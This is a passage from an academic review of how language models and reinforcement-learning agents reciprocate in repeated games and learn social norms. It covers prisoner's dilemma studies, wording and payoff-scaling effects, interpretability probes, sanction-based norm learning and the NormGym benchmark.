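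A language model's protests are hard to interpret for a different reason. Training rewards the model for predicting likely words, so it might disapprove of an act merely because people rarely describe that act with approval. Heyes explains children's protests in a similar way, and her remedy could work here too. A researcher could describe to the model an invented community in which most members break a rule, and check whether the model favours the rule or the majority's behaviour. The rule would have to be new, since the model might otherwise repeat a judgement from its training data.

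Networks that learn only from moves and rewards, such as those Weis and colleagues trained, avoid most of these problems. A researcher can reorder a partner's moves or insert an accidental defection without suggesting a familiar story. But these networks can't state the norm, and they receive no wording that a researcher could change.

A language model's only information about the situation, by contrast, is the wording of the prompt. A child who hears a game described differently can still see the same puppet holding the same stickers, but rewriting a prompt may change every part of the model's input, even if the payoffs and past moves stay the same. A different answer could then mean that the model has recognised a different norm, or that it was never responding to the partner's conduct.

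## Reciprocity in language models: partner, habit or wording

A language model that cooperates round after round may be returning its partner's cooperation, repeating its own last move, or responding to something in the prompt unrelated to the partner, such as the word "cooperate". A run of mutual cooperation looks the same in each case, so researchers need to look at what the model does after rounds in which at least one player defected.

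### Three contrasts

If a player's next move depends only on the last round, four probabilities describe its strategy. Let pCD be the probability that the player cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, with its own move written first, and define pCC, pDC and pDD in the same way. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separate the player's overall level of cooperation from three contrasts:

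- reciprocity = ½[(pCC + pDC) − (pCD + pDD)]
- persistence = ½[(pCC + pCD) − (pDC + pDD)]
- matching = ½[(pCC + pDD) − (pCD + pDC)]

Reciprocity measures how much the player's cooperation depends on the partner's last move, and persistence measures how much it depends on the player's own last move. Matching measures whether the player cooperates more after both made the same move. Each contrast lies between −1 and 1.

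| Player | pCC | pCD | pDC | pDD | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats its own last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never cooperates again after any defection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed example | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

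In the mixed example, a partner's cooperation raises the player's chance of cooperating from 0.7 to 0.9 if the player has just cooperated, and from 0.1 to 0.4 if it has just defected. These increases of 0.2 and 0.3 average to a reciprocity score of 0.25. The player's own cooperation raises that chance by 0.5 if the partner has just cooperated and by 0.6 if the partner has just defected, which gives a persistence score of 0.55. The player reciprocates, but its own last move affects its next move more than twice as much as its partner's does.

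A simpler measure, pCD − pDC, would be misleading because it equals persistence minus reciprocity, so strong persistence can hide a real response to the partner. Tit-for-tat scores −1, which makes a positive value look like the opposite of reciprocity. Yet the mixed example scores 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, even though its partner's cooperation always makes it more cooperative.

### Five models playing copies of themselves

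Han and colleagues measured the contrasts in five commercial models, each playing against copies of itself. In total, 10,000 pairs of players made 200,000 decisions over ten-round games. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, listed the outcomes as penalties to keep low, and called the moves Option A and Option B. It also stated the number of rounds and told the player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

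| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

All five models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, though the difference was small for Claude. Four models still reciprocated to some extent, but Qwen was a little less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated.

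High persistence can come from pooling games as well as from habit. If a model always cooperated in half its games and always defected in the other half, regardless of earlier moves, every cooperative move in the pooled data would follow another one, and persistence would be 1. Han and colleagues pooled games with different character lines, which strongly affected Qwen. It cooperated 7% of the time as a "cooperative" player and 80% as a "selfish" one. Han and colleagues suggest that the crime story made it unclear whether cooperating meant helping a partner in crime or helping the police.

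If Qwen had cooperated at those two rates and ignored every earlier move, pooling would have produced a persistence of about 0.54, most of the 0.75 observed. The same calculation gives about 0.04 for Claude, roughly the amount by which its persistence exceeded its reciprocity. The difference between the two rates explains much less of Gemini's and Grok's persistence, and almost none of GPT's. But other differences between games could also raise persistence, for example if a model chose a policy in the first round and kept to it. About 60% of Grok's ten-move sequences were all cooperation or all defection.

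Han and colleagues also compared each sequence with four standard strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. When a sequence matched none of them, a small recurrent network trained on simulated games chose the best-fitting label. Across these games and those of a sixth model, 94.6% of the tit-for-tat labels went to sequences that matched none of the four strategies.

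This is a good reason to be cautious when a study reports how often a model "plays tit-for-tat". It is weaker evidence that models rarely play tit-for-tat, because the labelling procedure never gave that label to a sequence that fitted more than one strategy, and unbroken cooperation fits several.

### When researchers choose the last round

Researchers can separate habit from reciprocity more cleanly if they assign the previous moves. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) called the moves L and R, used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and told each model what both players had done in the last round. They asked each model 50 times about each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Because they chose the model's own last move, differences between games could not explain a tendency to repeat it.

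The contrasts in this table follow from the paper's reported responses. The paper describes GPT-5 as falling between two strategies that differ only in pDC, so its other three values are the ones both strategies share.

| Model | pCC | pCD | pDC | pDD | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
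| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.16 |

Here reciprocity was positive in every model and at least as large as persistence. Persistence was negative in three of the five. Llama came closest to tit-for-tat, with some forgiveness, while Gemini and GPT-5 were closer to win-stay, lose-shift.

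These results do not contradict Han and colleagues', because the models and prompts were different. The prompt contained only a single round, which the model did not choose, so the model had no run of its own moves to continue. A habit might appear only when the prompt contains a longer record. Still, the results show that several language models respond to a partner's last move even when neither move has a suggestive name.

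### Changing the units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not affect a player who cares only about the payoffs, because their relative sizes stay the same. Han and colleagues tried ten multipliers between 0.01 and 1,000, and every model's cooperation rate changed. Grok's changed most, from 27% of rounds at the smallest multiplier to 91% at a multiplier of 2. Claude's highest and lowest rates differed by only 8.1 percentage points. The models' rates often moved in opposite directions, so averaging across models hid much of the effect.

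Unfamiliar number formats are one possible explanation, since payoffs below 1 are rare in ordinary text. In a small test with Gemini, writing the same payoffs with an extra decimal place changed cooperation by only about 0.01. Multiplying them by ten changed it by about 0.10, so the extra decimal place was not the main cause.

Grok's opening moves varied by 0.762 across the multipliers, even more than its later moves. The partner's behavior could not explain this, because the partner had not yet moved.

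However, a model's rate of cooperation can change even if it reciprocates just as strongly. Suppose a model cooperates with probability 0.9 after its partner cooperates and 0.5 after its partner defects. If two copies play for a long time, their rate of cooperation c satisfies c = 0.5 + 0.4c, so they cooperate in 83% of rounds. If new units lower both probabilities by 0.4, to 0.5 and 0.1, the rate falls to 17%, but reciprocity, the difference between them, is still 0.4. Han and colleagues' table of contrasts combines all the multipliers, so it cannot show whether Grok became less responsive to its partner or just less cooperative overall.

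### Changing the words

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) examined how wording affects models' behaviour and internal activity. They used four older open models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. In the prompt, they named the prisoner's dilemma, stated that both players defect in equilibrium, and called the moves Cooperate and Defect. Each game lasted 50 rounds.

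When the models had to answer in one word, the three larger ones cooperated with their own copies in every round, while Llama-3-8B did so in only about 2% of rounds. Asking the models to reason step by step made the larger ones much less cooperative on average, with Llama-3-70B defecting almost every time.

The larger models' cooperation depended on their partner even when they answered in one word. Any two of them cooperated throughout, but when one played against Llama-3-8B, both players ended up defecting. The reported results imply that the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds on average in those games.

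Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then examined the internal activity of Llama-3-8B with the logit lens, a method that estimates what a model would answer if processing stopped at a given layer. It takes the activity after each of the model's 32 layers and applies the final step that normally turns activity into words. Defect was more probable than Cooperate for about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of Cooperate then rose sharply to 0.95, and the last layer lowered it to 0.393.

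The two larger models they examined this way had a similar late surge, but ended at 0.821 (Llama-3-70B) and 0.589 (Qwen2.5-72B). Lekeas and Stamatopoulos say these final values match how cooperative the models are when they reason step by step. Their own behavioural results contradict this, because Llama-3-70B had the highest final value but almost never cooperated when reasoning step by step.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the activity, which gives stronger evidence than reading it. At layer 22 of Llama-3-8B, they set the activity along one direction to a series of values and left the rest unchanged. As the value rose, the probability of cooperating climbed steadily from 0 to 0.925, and the model still wrote fluent text. So this direction controls the choice in this model.

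It is less clear what the direction represents. When the researchers derived it again from new examples, they got an almost unrelated direction that had far less effect in the same test. They also tried the original direction in the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. Strengthening the direction made the model more likely to hunt hare, whereas a general feature for cooperation should have made it more likely to hunt stag.

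Finally, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos varied the description of the game. The table shows how often the first player cooperated when each model played a copy of itself and answered in one word.

| Description of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the statement about equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
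| Without the game's name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the name, each payoff doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Neutral labels ended the larger models' constant cooperation and the late surge in Llama-3-8B. The models still cooperated some of the time. Removing the game's name had a large effect on Llama-3-8B, which suggests the model had been defecting because it recognised the prisoner's dilemma. Changing the payoffs hardly affected the larger models, unlike in Han and colleagues' experiment, but the change was much smaller than theirs and involved only whole numbers.

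With neutral labels, Llama-3-8B's internal read-out mostly favoured whichever move both players had made in every earlier round. The model could therefore have been repeating its own moves or copying its partner's.

### Other models and other partners

Results from early models already varied widely. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had three models play 100 rounds against partners that defected at different rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated when the partner defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was exploitative unless its partner always cooperated.

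The amount of game history Llama 2 was given also affected its play. The 2024 preprint of *Nicer Than Humans* describes a test in which steady defection was the expected response. Llama 2 defected steadily when given only the last ten rounds, but when given the whole game, it drifted back to full cooperation after round 50. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 did not change in this way.

GPT-4 was far less forgiving. Akata, Schulz and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that it cooperated until its partner defected once, then defected for the rest of the game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that later cooperation from the partner did not change this. GPT-4 was responding to its partner, but it was not playing tit-for-tat. Its behaviour was not necessarily a mistake, since defecting can be the best choice when a game has a known end.

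More recent models can cooperate under neutral labels if they expect to meet the same partner again. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They called the moves A0 and A1 and told each model to maximise its own points. In dilemmas played only once, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected.

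The table shows how the average score in the prisoner's dilemma changed when the game continued. In this version, steady mutual defection scores 1 and steady mutual cooperation scores 2. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round only | 1.10 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 1.77 |
| A new partner each round, with its recent record | 1.41 |
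| The same, with its earlier partners' records too | 1.36 |

The labels were the same throughout, so a reaction to the word "cooperate" cannot explain the difference. The models were much worse at indirect reciprocity, which depends on how a partner has treated others. Across the games with changing partners, they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record.

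Studies disagree about whether language models take the length of the game into account. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' cooperation hardly changed with the probability of another round. Tewolde and colleagues found the same for repeated games when they varied this probability from 0.7 to 0.9. But with their payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner yields more than defecting whenever the probability is above 1/2, so even a rational player would have had no reason to change. Pal and colleagues tested probabilities as low as 1/2. As the game became more likely to end, GPT-5 and Gemini became less cooperative in some situations, while Claude and Llama did not change.

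*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) also provides direct evidence that models can follow changes in a partner's behaviour. Singh had partners switch strategy mid-game, and the models adjusted within a few rounds.

Cooperation between copies of the same model may have a different explanation. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel found that models cooperated when they inferred that the other player's choices would match their own, whether that player was a copy or a stranger. A player that expects its partner to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate even in a single round, with no favour to return. Han and colleagues' games, and the games in which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found constant cooperation, were mostly between copies, so this expectation could have contributed to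 the cooperation in them.

### Consequences for the dynamical account

Many language models play a game differently when it is reworded, even if their partners' moves stay the same. The dynamical account predicts no such difference. Grok responded to the units before its partner had done anything, and the larger Llama and Qwen models went from constant to occasional cooperation when the labels changed. In these cases, something in the prompt determined much of the behaviour, rather than the coupling between the players.

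A defender could reply that the wording sets the starting state or a parameter, such as the one-number agent's feedback weight, and that the players' moves determine what happens next. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's larger models fit this description fairly well. They settled into cooperation with each other and into defection with Llama-3-8B, as a system with two attractors would. But nobody tested whether their cooperation would recover from a single defection, so we don't know whether these states are stable.

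The reply also makes the account harder to test, because if wording can change any parameter, the account no longer predicts which changes of wording matter. It would need a specific prediction, such as that new units change the starting state but not the response to a given history. Researchers could test this by giving a model identical histories in different units, as Pal and colleagues did for a single set of payoffs, and measuring the three contrasts each time.

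The short games are another reason for caution. Ten rounds leave little time for a pair to settle into a pattern, and players who know which round is the last have less reason to reciprocate near the end. But the announced ending had little effect on the five models Pal and colleagues tested. In games of exactly ten rounds, four cooperated throughout, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round. Because no model defected earlier, we can't tell from these games how the models would have retaliated or forgiven.

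A more serious objection is that some prompts gave the models a role. If an experimenter asks someone to play a selfish criminal, she may act selfishly whatever her partner does, and we would not conclude that she never returns favours. Even one sentence can have a similar effect on a model. When Pal and colleagues added "Try to get more points than the other agent", four of the five models chose to defect in every situation. Han and colleagues' persistence scores may therefore partly measure how well the models stayed in character. This objection does not explain the effect of units, because the role was the same at every multiplier.

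### Consequences for the other accounts

If the account that stresses re-coding of inputs is right, a model with an abstract feature for "my partner helped me" should make the same choices whether helping was called Cooperate or Circle, and whether it was worth 3 points or 300. Labels and units do affect these models' choices, which is evidence against the idea that such a feature controls those choices. The direction in Llama-3-8B is further evidence, because it favoured cooperation in one game and hunting hare in another.

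The best reply is that words are evidence about what an action is. A player who hears that her partner "defected" learns more than one who hears that he chose "Circle", and may reasonably react more strongly. A model could have a feature for favours that suggestive words activate strongly and payoff tables only weakly. This would explain the effect of labels but not of units, since in a game with no real stakes, a penalty of 0.06 rather than 0.1 means the same as 6 rather than 10.

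Pal and colleagues' results give the re-coding account more support. Their models had to work out from the payoffs which neutral label helped the partner, and all five reciprocated. But 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the standard payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, so the models may have recognised the game and applied what they had read about it. Changing the payoffs made some of them change strategy, though often in sensible ways, such as cooperating less when they had more to lose by cooperating. A fairer conclusion is that language models can recognise a favour in a disguised game, but that other features of the prompt can have more influence on which move they choose.

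The embodied account fits well with language models' sensitivity to wording. If the models borrow their norms from human writing, they might respond more reliably to the vocabulary of cooperation than to the exchange itself. But a model without a body reciprocated even when the game was described in neutral terms. The account would not lead us to expect this unless the model had also borrowed knowledge of the game.

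None of the experiments tests whether reciprocity becomes re-coded knowledge that a model can describe and revise. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models wrote before choosing. Most concerned the model's own score and the best response to the other player. Models occasionally cited reciprocity in games with the same partner, and almost never cited conformity to a social norm. Written reasons may not reveal what caused a choice, but these are consistent with the instruction to maximise points. Because a model can return every favour just to raise its score, returning favours is evidence that it conforms to a norm of reciprocity but not that it follows one.

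## Learning an unfamiliar norm from other agents' reactions

Reciprocity is a poor choice for studying how agents learn norms from one another, because they can arrive at it in other ways. Returning favours often benefits them, and language models have read about it. An arbitrary norm avoids both problems. Suppose the customers of a café always leave by the left door, although the other doors work just as well, and frown at anyone who doesn't. A newcomer couldn't work out this norm from the doors and couldn't have read about it, so she has to learn it from what the other customers do and how they react. Following the norm still benefits her, because she avoids the frowns, so an agent that learns such a norm may only be conforming.

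### A taboo on a harmless berry

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a pointless taboo could help a group learn a useful one. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train populations of 12 networks, with eight at a time foraging in a shared two-dimensional world. Each network started with random weights and saw only the pixels around its own agent. A berry was worth 4 points, but pink berries were poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had done the harm.

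Agents could also fire a punishing beam. The user lost 20 points and the target lost 35. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the others saw it change colour, but it could not see its own colour change. Anyone who hit an agent marked in this way gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboo, with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

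The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. The taboo also eventually raised the group's total score, even though each correct punishment lowered it by a net 20 points, the value of five healthy berries. Adding the pointless taboo raised the total further in the middle of training, with a clear difference in the fourth and fifth of ten periods. In an earlier paper on the same idea, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) also reported the benefit in the middle stages.

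The order in which the agents learned suggests why. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer taboo berries. Punishing is the same skill whichever taboo an agent has broken, but agents have to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. The pointless taboo gave agents more practice at punishing, so they punished poison-eating faster and more reliably, which made the poison easier to identify.

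Populations that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 with one taboo and −0.39 with two, and the weaker correlation could be chance. Köster and colleagues also placed single agents in a room that was empty except for one object. Agents trained with both taboos punished a marked agent sooner and were slower to approach the poisonous berry. They also avoided the harmless taboo berry, although no other agent was there to punish them. This looks like an internalised norm, but the agents may never have learned to check whether others were watching.

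The experiment shows that sanctions alone can teach a network an arbitrary prohibition. It does not show a group developing one, because the researchers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded the agents that punished them.

### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents determine the content of the norm. Each agent had one network that chose its actions and another, a classifier, that predicted from a single image whether the group would punish the agent in view. The classifiers learned from a public record of every occasion when one agent could have zapped another, with zapping counted as disapproval and not zapping as approval. An agent received a bonus for zapping when its own classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large for zapping otherwise.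 These rewards gave agents a built-in incentive to punish whatever the group punished.

In one of the two games, 16 agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the larger its share of the field, so the group gained by agreeing on one. Half the agents got double points for red and half for green, while none preferred blue. Each agent also did better by eating while others planted. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and tended to turn grey after eating, so the others could see who was planting each colour and who wasn't planting.

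Over 20 training runs, groups with the classifier planted more than half the field in a single colour on average, and earned more than groups without it. They did not zap less often, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they zapped. Some groups settled on blue. If blue happened to be common early in training, the classifiers learned to predict punishment for other behaviour, and the resulting punishments made blue even more common.

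Both families of explanation apply to this result. The classifier reduces an image to one useful feature, whether the group would punish what it shows. Coupling between the agents amplified small accidents until the group settled on a colour. Groups that had almost filled the field with one colour changed little later in training, as we would expect near an attractor. A stricter test would be to replant part of the field in another colour and check whether the group restores the original.

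When a norm succeeds, there can also be fewer punished violations for newcomers to learn from. In the second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers keep learning throughout training. The group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that agents had stopped committing certain violations, so the classifiers no longer received examples of them being punished and stopped identifying them as violations. In the main experiments, the researchers avoided this by freezing the classifiers early. Agents did better with classifiers trained only on the sanctions they had each seen than with no classifier, and better still with classifiers trained on the public record.

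These groups came close to developing a norm nobody had given them, and they enforced it against members who had not particularly harmed the punisher. But their reason for enforcing it was the bonus. The classifier also needs a visible cue, such as an agent's colour, and a broken promise may not leave one.

### Inferring a rule from what others leave alone

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that search for explicit rules instead. Each agent considers a set of possible norms written in a formal language. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on entering a cell with apples in someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as requiring a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted to clean it within 20 steps. The agent assumes that everyone else knows and shares the same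 norms while pursuing their own interests. When others pass up something they would want, the agent judges a prohibition more probable.

Such an agent can become confident that a norm exists without seeing anyone punished. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance of a norm against taking a neighbour's apples. She expects people who see such apples to take them 5% of the time if the norm exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Each time someone leaves the apples alone, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After five such cases the probability of the norm is 57%, and after ten it is 97%. A single theft would then lower it to 76%. Compliance is informative here only because people would often take the apples if there were no norm.

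Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than reinforcement learners that acquire norms from sanctions. The norms also persisted when newcomers replaced experienced agents, and groups whose members started with different beliefs could converge on shared norms.

Much of this speed comes from the researchers giving the agents a reasonably accurate model of the world and a vocabulary that already includes the terms "foreign territory" and "cleaned". The method therefore explains how an agent chooses among rules it can already express, but not how it acquires the features those rules use. It is also poorly suited to unstated norms such as conversational distance.

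### Norms as patterns to complete

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, start with an agent that already knows a lot about society. They model a person as an actor with something like a language model in her head. She decides what to do by continuing a text that contains what she observes, any relevant memories, and her answers to questions about the situation. The most important question is "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Leibo and colleagues do not claim that people literally talk to themselves this way.

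In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that eating apples is forbidden, this becomes less likely. If the table holds an apple and a plate, she doesn't need to remember that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is already in the network's weights.

Leibo and colleagues divide norms in the same way. Explicit norms, such as laws, are rules that people can state, and they affect behaviour when they enter the context. Implicit norms, such as conversational distance, are stored in the weights, and people know them by example but cannot state them precisely. Like Heyes, they hold that enough practice can make an explicit norm automatic, so that people follow it even when distracted.

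Under the theory, behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent, and it must also hold across a large group of mostly strangers. Two friends playing tit-for-tat do not meet this condition, and Bendor and Swistak likewise regard such arrangements as private.

In this theory, a sanction is information that makes the disapproved behaviour a less likely continuation for anyone who learns of it. Complaining to a friend about the prime minister's conduct may change your friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave, even though it does not punish the prime minister. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations with established norms will tend to maintain them and that new members will adopt them, mainly by observing sanctions.

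One objection to the theory is that it presupposes an agent that has already done most of the learning that needs explaining. Leibo and colleagues accept that it is less useful for explaining how culture began or how children acquire it. The theory can describe a migrant learning the customs of a new country, but not the rats that returned favours or the networks that learned to cooperate without any human text.

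Whether an agent stores a norm in its weights or in its context does not determine whether it can state the norm, although the theory links the two. Betley and colleagues trained a taste for risk into GPT-4o's weights, and the model described it. Conversely, a model might continue a pattern of examples in its context without being able to say what the pattern is.

Few observations would contradict the pattern-completion account, because pattern completion can imitate almost any way of deciding, including careful calculation of costs and benefits. The conjecture that newcomers adopt existing norms is easier to test.

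### Fifty hidden norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as newcomers to a simulated community. The newcomer moves around a grid representing a café and has to reach a target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. Five to nine scripted agents pursue their own goals. All of them are subject to a hidden norm, which any agent can physically break. An agent that breaks it is marked with a red cross for one step and loses 20 points, twice the reward for reaching a goal.

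The 50 norms fall into four families. Access norms restrict places, for example by forbidding one of the doors. Procedure norms govern how or when an agent moves, for example by allowing moves only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, which may have to bend or zigzag. Allocation norms divide seats, doors or space, for example by giving each of three shirt-colour groups its own exit.

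The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, where at least one other agent breaks the norm. At every step, the model chooses a move and writes down its current belief about the norm. It then takes its last written belief into three new episodes in the café and three in a different layout, such as a library. Li and colleagues arranged these episodes so that the shortest route would break the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

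The table gives the percentage of successful episodes. The first five columns of figures are for the café.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
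| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Network trained by reward alone | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Best person on each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 3.3% of episodes in the café. The scores are for models available in September 2026, and later models may score differently.

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than following it. The norms it did work out carried over well to new surroundings. It also did more than copy the other agents. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still had a perfect score on six of them. On one of the other two, it mistook the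 pauses for evidence of a queueing rule and missed a ban on one of the doors.

The human figure in the table uses only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so each result is the best of about four people's on average. If each person either succeeded or failed completely, with only a 41% chance of success, at least one of four people would still succeed 88% of the time. The figure shows that people can learn most of these norms, as Li and colleagues intended, but not that a typical person would do better than Claude Opus 5.

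### What the models learned from

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and receiving penalties. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score each belief against the true norm, and human raters agreed with about 70% of the scores in a sample. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

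In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep a distance from members of other groups. Over 56 steps, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without being penalized. Even if half of all violations went unpunished, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would be less than one in 10⁵⁰. The model gave up the belief only when it received a penalty itself. An agent of the kind that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built would have treated those moves as strong evidence against the rule.

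Part of the difference may come from how the models received the evidence. When the newcomer broke the norm, the model received a written report in the prompt and kept a record of the step in memory, whereas another agent's violation appeared only as a red cross in the current picture. A fairer comparison would report all violations in the same way. The difference in reporting explains less well why the models neglected compliant behaviour, because the prompt listed the other agents' current positions and their positions over the last ten steps.

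The results partly support Leibo and colleagues' conjecture that newcomers adopt existing norms. The best model did so about half the time, but these newcomers learned mostly from their own penalties, whereas in the theory, newcomers learn by watching others receive sanctions. Most people in the study said they relied either on watching others or equally on that and their own violations.

Objecting when someone else breaks a norm is one important sign of following it, and three-year-olds do this when a puppet gets a game wrong. The newcomer in NormGym cannot object because it can only move or wait.

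### Explicit and implicit learners

Only the model's written belief passed from the 200 steps of learning to the test, so any behavior a model had learned but could not describe would have been lost. NormGym therefore measures whether a language model can infer a norm and state it. Most people don't learn to keep their distance this way. Agarwal's models, which avoided five banned ingredients but could barely name them, would probably have failed such a test. Researchers could check for unstated learning by giving the model the record of its 200 steps at the test, without ever asking for a belief.

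The network trained by reward alone is closer to an implicit learner, since it never has to output a statement of the norm. Li and colleagues trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps in the café. The better of two designs succeeded in 44.4% of episodes with access norms in the café, but in only 8.3% in a new layout.

That drop is weak evidence that implicit knowledge of norms transfers badly, because the networks could barely navigate a new layout. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the same design achieved 98.3% of its goals in the café and 34.3% elsewhere. With the penalties, it spent over half its steps waiting, which avoids violations but makes no progress toward a goal. It also had no hidden state, so it could not remember, for example, whether it had already visited a zone that the norm required before sitting down. Vinitsky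 and colleagues' agents, which learned from sanctions against others, are a better model of implicit learning, although their norms were simpler.

Researchers can also put an unstated norm into words for a model. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 games in which two players, one as a pedestrian and one as a driver, adjusted their speeds as they approached a crossing. Five language models did badly in situations from these games. Some ran a higher risk of collision than people did, and one gave way too readily. Yang and colleagues then drew three principles from the successful human games: make the outcome clear early, let one side claim priority while the other yields, and respect whoever has the advantage. Adding these to the prompt improved all five models' coordination. The models' poor initial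 performance fits the embodied theorists' prediction that language models will be weaker at norms that people follow without writing about them, but the improvement suggests that stating such norms can make up for some of that weakness.

Training a model to learn norms for itself has proved harder. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, with three café episodes per norm. It succeeded in none of the 51 episodes before training and in 1 (2.0%) after training to choose permitted actions. Training it to also judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm raised this to 7 (13.7%). The advantage of adding judgement is promising but uncertain, because it rests on so few successes.

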